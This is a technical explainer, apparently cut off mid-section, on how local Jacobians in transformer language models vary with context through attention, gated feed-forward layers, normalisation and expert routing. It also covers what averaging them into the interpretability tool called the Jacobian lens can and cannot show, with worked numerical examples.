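# Local Jacobians in transformers: how they change with context, and what their average tells us

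## What is a local Jacobian in a transformer, and why would anyone average it?

A local Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how, for one particular text, a small change to a transformer's internal state at one layer alters its state at a later layer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what such networks compute internally, have used derivatives of this kind for years to trace individual computations. The matrix differs from one text to the next because the later layers' response to the same change depends on what else the text contains. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues averaged these matrices over a thousand prompts and used the result as a fixed translation from internal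 states into words. The AI company Anthropic developed this tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and presented it to a general audience in *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026). How well the average can replace the individual matrices depends on how similar they are.

### From tokens to scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this vector has 4,096 entries. At the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector, so information accumulates from layer to layer.

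The updates come from attention and feed-forward layers. In these models, attention computes the update at each position from a weighted mixture of information at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. A change at position t can therefore affect position t and later positions, but not earlier ones.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Vectors from the middle layers can't be translated into tokens so directly. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and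 only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. Reading a middle layer in words therefore requires some form of transport, a way to map a vector from that layer to the corresponding vector at the last layer.

### The derivative for one prompt

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $L$ be the final layer. The local Jacobian is

$$K_{\ell}(t,t') = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t.$$

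For a residual stream with $d$ entries, the local Jacobian is a $d \times d$ matrix, which has close to 17 million numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. There is one for every pair of positions in every prompt. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the later vector changes with entry $j$ of the earlier vector. Multiplying the matrix by a small change $\delta$ in the earlier vector gives the first-order effect on the later vector, which is the part of the response proportional to $\delta$.

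The chain rule of calculus breaks this matrix into pieces. Within a single position, each layer computes $h_{k+1} = h_k + f_k(h_k)$, so its own Jacobian is $I + A_k$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the vector passing through unchanged and $A_k$ is the derivative of the update. Two layers in a row give

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1.$$

The four terms are four paths. A change can bypass both updates, pass through either one alone, or pass through the first and then the second. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ such paths. Attention adds paths that move between positions. If $M_k(s',s)$ denotes the derivative of the vector at position $s'$ after layer $k$ with respect to the vector at position $s$ before it, the full expression is

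$$K_{\ell}(t,t') = \sum_{t = s_\ell \le s_{\ell+1} \le \dots \le s_L = t'} M_{L-1}(s_L, s_{L-1}) \cdots M_{\ell}(s_{\ell+1}, s_\ell),$$

a sum over every route through the positions and a product of layer Jacobians along each route.

Each factor in the product depends on the activations where it is evaluated, and therefore on the prompt. The product has more factors when the source layer is further from the end. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) notes that a longer product gives more opportunity for uneven stretching, rotation and distortion specific to the sample.

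*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes exact layer Jacobians for three open models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the size of the update part, $J - I$, to the size of the whole Jacobian, $J$, fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. The update therefore dominates in early layers, while the identity part $I$, which passes the vector through unchanged, contributes much more in late layers.

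### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, $h = (a, b)$, and all later layers together compute $y = (a + ab,\; b)$. The second entry acts as a gate on the first. The Jacobian is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1+b & a \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Prompt A produces $h = (1, 2)$, so the later vector is $(3, 2)$. Prompt B produces $h = (1, -3)$ and a later vector of $(-2, -3)$. The two Jacobians and their mean are

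$$K_A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad K_B = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \bar{K} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In prompt A, a change of $(0.1, 0.1)$ has a first-order effect of $(0.4, 0.1)$, close to the true effect of $(0.41, 0.1)$. For a change ten times as large, the Jacobian gives $(4, 1)$, but the true effect is $(5, 1)$. The first-order approximation is accurate only for small changes, and how small they must be depends on the curvature of the function.

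The mean brings in a separate kind of error, which remains however small the change:

| Jacobian | Effect of adding 0.1 to the first entry | Effect of adding 0.1 to the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Prompt B | (−0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Mean of the two | (0.05, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The mean is exact for the second entry in both prompts, but it is wrong for the first entry in both and has the wrong sign in prompt B. The averaged matrix alone doesn't show which of its columns are reliable. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) state that there is no general reason to expect an average Jacobian to behave like any of the Jacobians in it.

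### Why average, then?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a Jacobian from a single prompt is too specific, because it mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of the concept. Suppose a direction in the residual stream represents France. A push along it might raise the score of "Paris" in a sentence about capitals and the score of "French" in a sentence about languages. If the same push also tends to raise the score of "France" wherever the subject could come up, that effect recurs across prompts, while the others vary and may average out. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, give the same reason for using an averaged matrix to find directions that express a model's doubt or certainty.

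The idea had a precedent in the work of Hernandez and colleagues, who in 2023 averaged Jacobians over a few examples of a single relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. The J-lens extends the average to text in general. For each source layer it defines

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

and applies the result to an activation, followed by the model's own last steps:

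$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm the final normalisation. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Because the average includes later positions $t'$ as well as the present one, a high rank indicates a word that the activation disposes the model to say now or further on, which need not be the next word.

Setting $J_\ell = I$ in the formula gives the logit lens, an older method that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate vector, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This assumption is tolerable near the end of the network, where the pass-through is strong, but poor in earlier layers. The identity also makes up a good part of many averaged Jacobians. According to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*,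 the notes to a public set of lenses, transport through a randomly initialised copy of that model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with transport through the trained one. With the identity removed from the comparison, the similarity dropped to 0.008. Two averaged Jacobians can therefore look alike because they share the identity, regardless of what either model learned.

### How Anthropic computes the average

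The standard lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can compute the derivative of one output number with respect to every internal vector in a single backward pass. Each pass therefore gives one row of every source layer's Jacobian. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,096 passes per prompt, or about 4 million for the whole corpus, which in practice run in batches. The model's weights don't change. According to the documentation of Anthropic's code, *jacobian-lens*, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens.

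The order of operations matters here. The published pseudocode starts each backward pass from all target positions simultaneously, so the gradient that arrives at source position $t$ is already a sum over every $t' \ge t$. The code then takes the mean over source positions, and finally the mean over prompts:

$$\hat{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=t}^{T} K^{(p)}_\ell(t,t').$$

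For a sequence of 128 tokens, the code divides by 128, whereas a plain mean over position pairs would divide by the number of pairs, 8,256. The code's matrix is therefore 64.5 times as large. This doesn't affect the readout if all sequences have the same length, because every entry is scaled by the same factor and the final normalisation removes it. When lengths differ, the factor varies between prompts, and longer texts get more weight than they would in an equal average of each prompt's pair mean.

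The expectation in the definition could also mean averaging over targets for each source position, then over sources. This gives a different weighting even when all sequences have the same length. The last token of a sequence, which has only itself as a target, would count as much as the first token with its 128 targets. In the published estimator, each source-target pair has equal weight, so early source positions supply most of the terms. Short distances are also more common than long ones, with 128 pairs at a lag of zero (source and target at the same position) and one pair at a lag of 127. In their theory, Ostrow and colleagues instead weight every lag equally, starting at one token ahead.

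Implementations also differ in details that aren't in the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, Gurnee and colleagues used the penultimate layer as the target because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. The lenses for Olmo 3 do the same and skip the first four source positions as well as the last. According to their notes, an error can easily go unnoticed. Using the vector that enters a block instead of the one that leaves it produced a matrix for the neighbouring layer, which still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published lens.

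### Readout, intervention, replacement

A derivative takes a small change as its input, but the lens multiplies the averaged derivative by an entire activation, and nothing in calculus guarantees that the product is meaningful. One can make three claims for the matrix $J_\ell$, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the averaged Jacobian works as a readout. This requires the top-ranked tokens to name something the activation represents, but the exact scores matter little. Suppose the vocabulary in the two-dimensional example has two tokens, "yes" with the unembedding row $(1, 0)$ and "no" with the row $(0, 1)$. Ignoring normalisation, which does not affect the order, the true scores for "yes" and "no" in prompt A are 3 and 2, and the averaged matrix gives 2.5 and 2. In prompt B the true scores are −2 and −3, and the averaged matrix gives −2.5 and −3. The averaged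 matrix ranks the tokens correctly in both prompts even though its score for "yes" is wrong. A real test is harder to design because the lens is supposed to find concepts the model may never output, so agreement with the eventual output cannot show whether it has found them.

To guide interventions, the matrix has to identify directions that change the model's behaviour. Each token has a J-lens vector, $v = J_\ell^\top u$, where $u$ is the token's row of the unembedding. Researchers add this vector to an activation to promote a concept or project it out to suppress one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this use as largely absent from earlier lenses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) supports it by pointing out that, because averaging is linear, the averaged vector is exactly the direction of steepest first-order increase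 in the token's average score across contexts. This does not guarantee an increase in any single prompt. In the example, the vector for "yes" is $(0.5, 1)$, and a small step along it raises the score at a rate of 2.5 in prompt A and zero in prompt B. The argument also ignores curvature, which tends to matter at the step sizes used in practice.

The strongest claim is that $J_\ell$ can replace the later layers, so that $J_\ell h_\ell$ is close to the final vector. Even the correct local Jacobian does not guarantee this. In prompt A it turns $(1, 2)$ into $(5, 2)$, while the true later vector is $(3, 2)$. A first-order approximation estimates changes around a known point and adds them to the output at that point, which the lens formula omits. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that full transformers have the same problem, since their ordinary Jacobian does not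 reproduce the output even at the input where it is computed. Gurnee and colleagues describe their lens as replacing all subsequent layers with one matrix, but this describes the calculation and does not claim that the result is accurate. The J-lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage, arguing that the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the computation behind it.

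## How does attention make the derivative depend on the prompt?

An attention layer has several heads, each of which mixes vectors from the tokens using its own attention weights. A small change to one token's residual stream can affect a head's output because it changes the vector that the token contributes and may also change the attention weights. The rest of the prompt influences the size of both effects and can reverse the direction of the second.

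### The derivative of one head

Let $x_s$ be a head's input from position $s$, which is the residual stream at that position after normalisation. The head multiplies it by fixed matrices to obtain a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V x_s$. To compute its output at position $t$, it also forms a query $q = W_Q x_t$ and compares this with the key of every position up to $t$:

$$e_s = \frac{q^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(e_s)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(e_i)}, \qquad o = \sum_{i \le t} a_i v_i.$$

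Here $e_s$ is the score of position $s$, $a_s$ its attention weight, $o$ the head's output and $d_h$ the number of entries in the query. The weights together form the attention pattern. Another fixed matrix maps $o$ back into the residual stream, but it multiplies every term below in the same way, so the formulas omit it.

Suppose $x_s$ changes slightly at some position before $t$. The value $v_s$ changes at the rate $W_V$ and enters the sum with weight $a_s$, which gives a contribution of $a_s W_V$. The key changes too, so the score $e_s$ changes at the rate $q^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_h}$. Because the weights add up to 1, a higher score for one token raises its weight and lowers all the others:

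$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial e_s} = a_i(\delta_{is} - a_s),$$

where $\delta_{is}$ is 1 if $i = s$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each of these changes by the corresponding value and adding them up gives $a_s(v_s - o)$. The full derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_s} = \underbrace{a_s W_V}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\frac{a_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(v_s - o)\,q^\top W_K}_{\text{pattern term}}.$$

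Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, derive the same formula for a method that selects which tokens to train on.

Only $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the same in every prompt. The query comes from the target position, the weight $a_s$ depends on the scores of all visible tokens, and the output $o$ depends on their values as well. Beyond the first layer, even $v_s$ depends on other tokens, because earlier attention layers have added information from them to $x_s$.

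The value term is a fixed matrix multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and other tokens can change only that number. The pattern term is an outer product, so it responds only to input changes along $W_K^\top q$ and shifts the output only along $v_s - o$. Both directions vary with the prompt.

When the source and target positions coincide, the change also alters the query, and with it every score. This adds a query term:

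$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{i\le t} a_i\,(v_i - o)(k_i - \bar{k})^\top W_Q, \qquad \bar{k} = \sum_{i\le t} a_i k_i.$$

The sum is a weighted covariance between the values and keys of the visible tokens. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (Do and Thai, 2026) shows that the query term is zero if all the attended tokens have identical representations, since shifting weight between identical vectors doesn't change the head's output. More generally, the rank of the query term is at most the number of independent directions in which the attended tokens differ. With $T$ visible tokens, this number is at most $T-1$, a bound that also appears in *Echo* (2026). The first token of a sequence can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1, its pattern and query terms are both zero, and the derivative of the head is exactly $W_V$.

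### Saturation and reversal with two tokens

Suppose only two earlier tokens have appreciable weight, and let $g = e_1 - e_2$ be the gap between their scores. The weight of token 1 is then $a = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and its sensitivity to the gap is $a(1-a)$. At equal scores, the weight is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.25. At a gap of 4, the weight is 0.982 and the sensitivity is about 0.018. The head is then saturated, and the same small change in a score shifts the attention pattern about 14 times less than at equal scores.

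The output is $o = a v_1 + (1-a)v_2$, so $v_1 - o = (1-a)(v_1 - v_2)$ and the pattern term becomes

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(v_1 - v_2)\,q^\top W_K.$$

The other token's value appears with a minus sign. Suppose the values are single numbers, with $v_1 = 1$, and a change to token 1 raises its value by 0.02 and its score by 0.1. The table gives the first-order effect on the head's output for three choices of token 2's value.

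| Value of token 2 | Value term, equal scores | Pattern term, equal scores | Total, equal scores | Total, gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.010 | −0.025 | −0.015 | 0.018 |

Token 1 and the change made to it are the same throughout. When the scores are equal, replacing token 2 reverses the sign of the pattern term, and in the last row it also reverses the sign of the total. The pattern terms cancel in the mean of the three totals, leaving only the value term, 0.010. When the scores differ by 4, token 2 has little effect and the three totals are close together.

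Saturation thus makes a head's derivative more uniform as long as the same token keeps nearly all the weight. Liu and colleagues point out that the pattern term vanishes as the weight approaches either 0 or 1. A weight near 0 also removes the value term, because both terms contain the factor $a_s$, so only a weight near 1 makes the pattern term small compared with the value term. In the two-token case, the ratio of the pattern term to the value term is proportional to $1-a$, which is 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.982 at a gap of −4.

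*Echo* shows that highly concentrated attention also suppresses the derivative with respect to the query. When there are many tokens, the quantity $1 - \sum_i a_i^2$ summarises how far a head is from saturation. It is zero when one token has all the weight, and it equals the trace of the matrix of derivatives $\partial a_i/\partial e_s$. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this trace to separate attention patterns that a small update would change substantially from those it would barely affect.

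A large intervention can redirect a saturated head even though the derivative of its attention pattern is small. If token 1's score starts 4 above the other token's and an intervention lowers it by 4, token 1's weight falls from 0.982 to 0.5. The first-order estimate is 0.91.

### Several layers, and the retrieval of a fact

Along a route that passes through two heads, from position $s$ to $u$ and then from $u$ to $t$, the chain rule multiplies their derivatives. Writing $V_k$ for the value matrix of head $k$, $a_k$ for its weight on this route and $P_k$ for its pattern term gives

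$$(a_2V_2 + P_2)(a_1V_1 + P_1) = a_2a_1V_2V_1 + a_2V_2P_1 + P_2\,a_1V_1 + P_2P_1.$$

The attention weights along a route also multiply. On a route through three heads, the pure value path has a factor of 0.73 if each weight is 0.9, but only 0.001 if each weight is 0.1. Moderate differences between two attention patterns can therefore make the resulting Jacobians very different.

Suppose a model uses two attention heads to complete the prompt "The passport is in the blue drawer and the ticket is in the red one. The passport is in the". In an early layer, one head moves information about the passport to the position of "blue" and information about the ticket to the position of "red". In a later layer, the other head at the final token forms a query for the passport. This query matches the key at "blue", so the head gives that position a weight near 1 and copies the colour to the final position.

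In this prompt, a small change at "blue" strongly affects the final position through the value term of the later head. The same change at "red" has almost no effect, because both terms carry a weight near zero. If the second sentence begins with "The ticket" instead, these effects are swapped. A change at the first "passport" can affect the answer through the later head's pattern term (the product $P_2\,a_1V_1$ above), because the early head carries the change to "blue", where it alters the key. This effect is weak while the later head is saturated, but it would be strong if "blue" and "red" had similar scores.

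The residual stream at "blue" is the same in both versions of the prompt, since the text up to that point is identical. But the local Jacobian from "blue" to the final token is large in one version and nearly zero in the other. The prompts differ only in later text, so no rule that takes only the source activation as input could predict both matrices.

Gurnee and colleagues observed this kind of selectivity in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" at the positions of the user's message. The word "lightning" appeared in the reply at the point where the model had to name the thought, and not before. The source change was the same for every target position, but it strongly affected only one of them. Because the intervention was large, the result illustrates the dependence on context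 but does not measure a derivative.

Measured derivatives show that a position's influence depends on the particular text. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) estimated how strongly the output scores of Qwen2.5-0.5B depend on each input token. They compared this with the attention the token receives across all heads, weighted by the size of the vector each head copies from it. After they removed the effect of position, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. When the attention came from one document and the derivatives from another, the correlation was 0.022.

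The correlation does not show that attention weights are the ultimate cause. Maiorca and colleagues also examined Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism. Each token's influence in these models matched transformer attention about as well as token influence in a transformer did. It seems that the text largely determines which tokens matter, and that attention is one way for a model to use them selectively.

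### How much of the derivative comes from the pattern?

Before training, the pattern term is close to zero. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows that random weights give scores near zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly, and the pattern term shrinks relative to the value term as the head gets wider. The derivative of the final output then varies smoothly with position, and the beginning and end of the prompt have the most influence regardless of the text.

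Training changes this quickly. The same paper trains a newly initialised Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps and, within about 50 steps, finds sharp spikes at individual positions. In the fully trained model, spikes appear wherever one document excerpt ends and an unrelated one begins. The paper attributes the early spikes to the pattern and query terms, but it measures the complete derivative. Uneven attention weights could produce spikes through the value term alone, so the experiment doesn't show which term is responsible.

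Maiorca and colleagues did calculate the derivatives of attention layers with and without the terms that involve keys and queries. They wanted to know whether the contributions of different heads cancel. Their measure divides the size of the heads' summed contribution by the total of their individual sizes:

| Model | Value term only | With pattern term | With pattern and query terms |
|---|---|---|---|
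| Pythia-410M, untrained | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Pythia-410M, trained | 0.382 | 0.448 | 0.435 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.283 | 0.458 | 0.448 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.387 | 0.395 | 0.376 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.216 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

The untrained model shows no difference, which agrees with the theory for random weights. In OPT-1.3B the pattern term raises the ratio by more than half. The ratio expected for heads that neither reinforce nor cancel one another rises almost as much, from 0.295 to 0.459. That expected ratio depends only on how the total is divided among the heads, so the pattern term must be large in a few heads and small in most. The small changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B could mean either that the pattern term is small or that it is spread across heads in much the same way as the value term.

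Do and Thai measured more directly how the attention pattern affects a change. At one position in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they computed the value, pattern and query terms separately, then looked for directions in which a change shrinks if the attention weights stay fixed but grows if the weights can respond. They found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every direction behaves this way. Computing the derivative with fixed attention weights would therefore wrongly indicate that the layer shrinks changes in these directions.

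Such reversals seem to be rare among arbitrary directions, since a random search at the same position found none within its budget. Do and Thai did find them in all four models they tested, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In most of the sampled cases, the query term alone was enough to cause the reversal. Within a single layer, the query term affects only the position where the change occurs, so this result is little evidence about transport to later tokens. The comparison between models also used only two prompts per model and random 64-dimensional subspaces, which is too little to establish how common the effect is.

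Liu and colleagues argue that one can usually ignore the pattern term for later tokens. They plotted the attention weight $a_s$ against the distance $\lVert v_s - o\rVert/\sqrt{d_h}$ for many pairs of tokens during fine-tuning, and in most pairs at least one of the two was small. This is good evidence that the pattern term is small in absolute size for most pairs. It is weaker evidence that the value term dominates, because a low attention weight makes the value term small too. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ doesn't show that the value term dominates either, because the query's norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d_h}$ when its entries keep the same typical size. The rare pairs with both a high weight and a large distance may also matter most, as when a head retrieves one fact from several candidates.

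All three sets of measurements are of single attention layers. They don't show how much of a Jacobian spanning most of a network, the kind the J-lens averages, comes from the pattern terms.

### The frozen-QK lens

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much changes in the attention pattern contribute to the averaged Jacobian by computing a frozen-QK version of the J-lens. In this version, they set the gradients through queries (Q) and keys (K) to zero during the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same, so every prompt keeps its own attention weights, but the derivative treats these weights as constants. For a single head, this leaves only $a_s W_V$, which captures the information the head moves but not the effect of a change on where it attends.

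The researchers compared several recipes for the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One test measured how highly the lens ranked an unstated word that the model has to work out on the way to its answer, such as "Mars" when the answer is "red". The recipes performed fairly similarly, though a plain mean with the penultimate layer as the target did slightly better than the rest. In another test, the researchers removed the lens vector for the unstated word from the model's activations and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Freezing the attention pattern sometimes increased this causal effect.

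The similar readout scores suggest that the J-lens can find these words without the pattern term. The term may be small in most prompts. It may also be large in individual prompts but cancel in the average, as in the two-token example, or survive the average without changing the order of the top words. If it cancels, local Jacobians differ a great deal from one another, and the averaged matrix doesn't show the differences. Readout scores can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing the frozen and full Jacobians for each prompt before averaging.

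A likely reason for the larger causal effect is that the pattern term adds noise to the average. Its direction depends on which other tokens are present, and a thousand prompts may not be enough to cancel it completely. Gurnee and colleagues also note that Jacobians from individual prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed, so a few extreme cases can dominate the mean. Without the pattern term, a lens vector might correspond more closely to the information that heads copy.

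Removing a vector that overlaps more with the activation takes away more of the activation, which could by itself explain a larger change in the output. Removing the same amount in each case would help rule this out. The vector also comes from the frozen derivative, which leaves out changes in attention, but the intervention runs in the complete model, where attention patterns can change. The measured effect can therefore include those changes.

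Even with the attention pattern frozen, the Jacobian varies between prompts because each prompt has its own attention weights. If a head gives a source position a weight of 0.98 in one prompt and 0.02 in another, its frozen derivatives are $0.98\,W_V$ and $0.02\,W_V$. Their average, $0.5\,W_V$, has the right direction but the wrong size for both. With several heads, the direction can be wrong too, because each head has its own value matrix and the prompt determines how much each one contributes to the sum.

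Across layers, the average derivative depends on which heads are active together. Suppose two heads on a route each have a weight of 1 in half of the prompts and 0 in the rest. The route's average strength is 0.5 if they are active in the same prompts and 0 if they are active in opposite halves, although each head's average weight is 0.5 in both cases. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) froze the other nonlinear parts of the network as well and still obtained different matrices for every input sequence. The frozen-QK lens does not freeze those other parts, so its derivatives also vary with the feed-forward gates and the normalisation.

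## How do gates, normalisation and expert routing change the derivative?

Feed-forward layers and normalisation process each position separately, so the rest of the prompt can affect their derivatives at a position only by changing the activation there. The effect can still be strong. A neuron can pass on a small change in one prompt and reverse it in another, and in models with expert routing, two similar activations can go through entirely different weights.

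### Gated feed-forward layers

Let $x$ be the normalised input at one position. As Golden describes, Llama 3.2 uses a gated feed-forward layer of the form

$$f(x) = W_d\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the product is a neuron. It has a gate input, from $g = W_g x$, and a value, from $u = W_u x$. The matrix $W_d$ maps the neurons back to the residual stream. The product rule gives two terms:

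$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \underbrace{W_d\,\text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}'(g)\odot u\big)\,W_g}_{\text{gate term}} + \underbrace{W_d\,\text{diag}\big(\text{SiLU}(g)\big)\,W_u}_{\text{value term}}.$$

The slope of the SiLU function is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. At an input of 2 this is 0.88 + 0.21 = 1.09, and at −2 it is 0.12 − 0.21 = −0.09. The slope is zero near −1.28, approaches 1 for large positive inputs and approaches 0 for large negative ones. In a simpler layer without the factor $W_u x$, the slope alone would determine how a neuron scales a small change in its input. The neuron would amplify the change slightly at 2, block it near −1.28, and at −2 reverse its sign and shrink it to about a tenth of its original size.

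In a gated layer, the slope is multiplied by the neuron's value, which can be negative. The table shows the first-order change in one neuron's output.

| Gate input | Value | Effect of adding 0.1 to the gate input | Effect of adding 0.1 to the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.176 |
| −2 | 1 | −0.009 | −0.024 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.109 | 0.176 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.009 | −0.024 |

Flipping the sign of the value flips the sign of the gate term without changing its size. At a gate input of −10, both effects are below 0.0001 for values of this size, so the neuron is effectively switched off.

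Each neuron affects the residual stream along a fixed direction, its column of $W_d$. It responds to input changes along a mixture of two other fixed directions, its rows of $W_g$ and $W_u$, in proportions that depend on the activation. Golden's frozen-coefficient map holds the SiLU output constant, which removes the gate term (from $W_g$) and keeps only the value term (from $W_u$).

The slopes at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to 1, so a neuron whose gate input is 2 in half of the prompts and −2 in the other half has a mean slope of 0.5.

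### RMS normalisation

Before each attention or feed-forward layer, models such as Llama divide the residual stream by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$:

$$y = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector before normalisation, $d$ is its number of entries and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A small change $\delta$ affects the numerator directly, but it also changes $r$, by $x^\top\delta/(dr)$. Combining the two effects gives

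$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right),$$

a formula that Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, use to study gradients during training. Because $dr^2$ is almost exactly $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the matrix in brackets removes the component of the change that lies along $x$. Making the whole vector longer doesn't change its direction, so it has almost no effect on the normalised vector.

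When $x = (3, 4)$ and both scales are 1, adding 0.1 to the first entry changes the normalised vector by (0.018, −0.014). The second normalised entry falls because the whole vector is now divided by a larger number. If $x = (30, 40)$, the same addition has a tenth of the effect.

In a model with thousands of dimensions, the projection removes only a tiny part of a change in a random direction, and the division by $r$ matters much more. The projection becomes important when the change is mostly along a direction that already dominates the activation.

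The pass-through path of the residual stream bypasses these normalisations. If the activation at one position doubles in length but keeps its direction, the next layer computes the same update. The derivative of that update halves, while the identity part of the Jacobian stays the same. The residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it, which may be one reason the identity made up more of the Jacobian in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

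Normalisation also makes the derivative of an update almost zero in the direction of the activation. Let $A$ be the derivative of a single attention or feed-forward update with respect to the activation $h$ at the same position. Then $Ah \approx 0$, so multiplying $h$ by the local Jacobian $I + A$ gives roughly $h$, without the update that the layer added. An averaged Jacobian doesn't have this property, because the direction with near-zero derivative differs between prompts.

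### Unusually large activations

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an extreme case. According to its summary of earlier work, massive activations are a few entries of the residual stream with very large, nearly constant values, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation.

Suppose 4,095 entries have a typical size of 1 and one entry is 1,000. The root mean square is then 15.7, so the normalised vector is about 16 times less sensitive to changes in the ordinary entries than it would be without the large one. Changing the large entry affects its own normalised value about 245 times less again, because the change lies almost entirely along the direction that the projection removes.

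Attention can have the opposite effect at these positions. The first token is often an attention sink: many heads give it a high weight even when it carries little information. A change to its value then reaches many later positions. Chen, Lin and Yao measured this with the gradient of the training loss. This gradient is the derivative of a single number, but it passes through the same layer Jacobians. At the first token's normalised attention input, it was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 positions. This held in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, and in smaller models they trained themselves.

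Chen, Lin and Yao also measured how the gradient changed as it passed back through the normalisation in two of the small models. It shrank most where the activation was largest, and in most layers the total gradient in the residual stream changed little. To test whether the two effects are connected, they trained models with a modification that weakens gradients through the attention values. Massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. This supports their explanation that large activations develop in training partly because they offset the concentrated gradients.

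Derivatives at the first few positions therefore combine unusually strong attention paths with unusually strong shrinkage, so they may not be typical of the rest of the text. The lens fit in *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, leaves out the first 16 positions because of attention sinks.

### Expert routing with a fixed selection

A layer in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has multiple feed-forward networks, called experts. A small component, the router, selects only a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token.

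The router first computes a score $z_e = w_e^\top x$ for every expert $e$, where $w_e$ is a fixed vector and $x$ is again the normalised input. It keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. A softmax over those scores gives their weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

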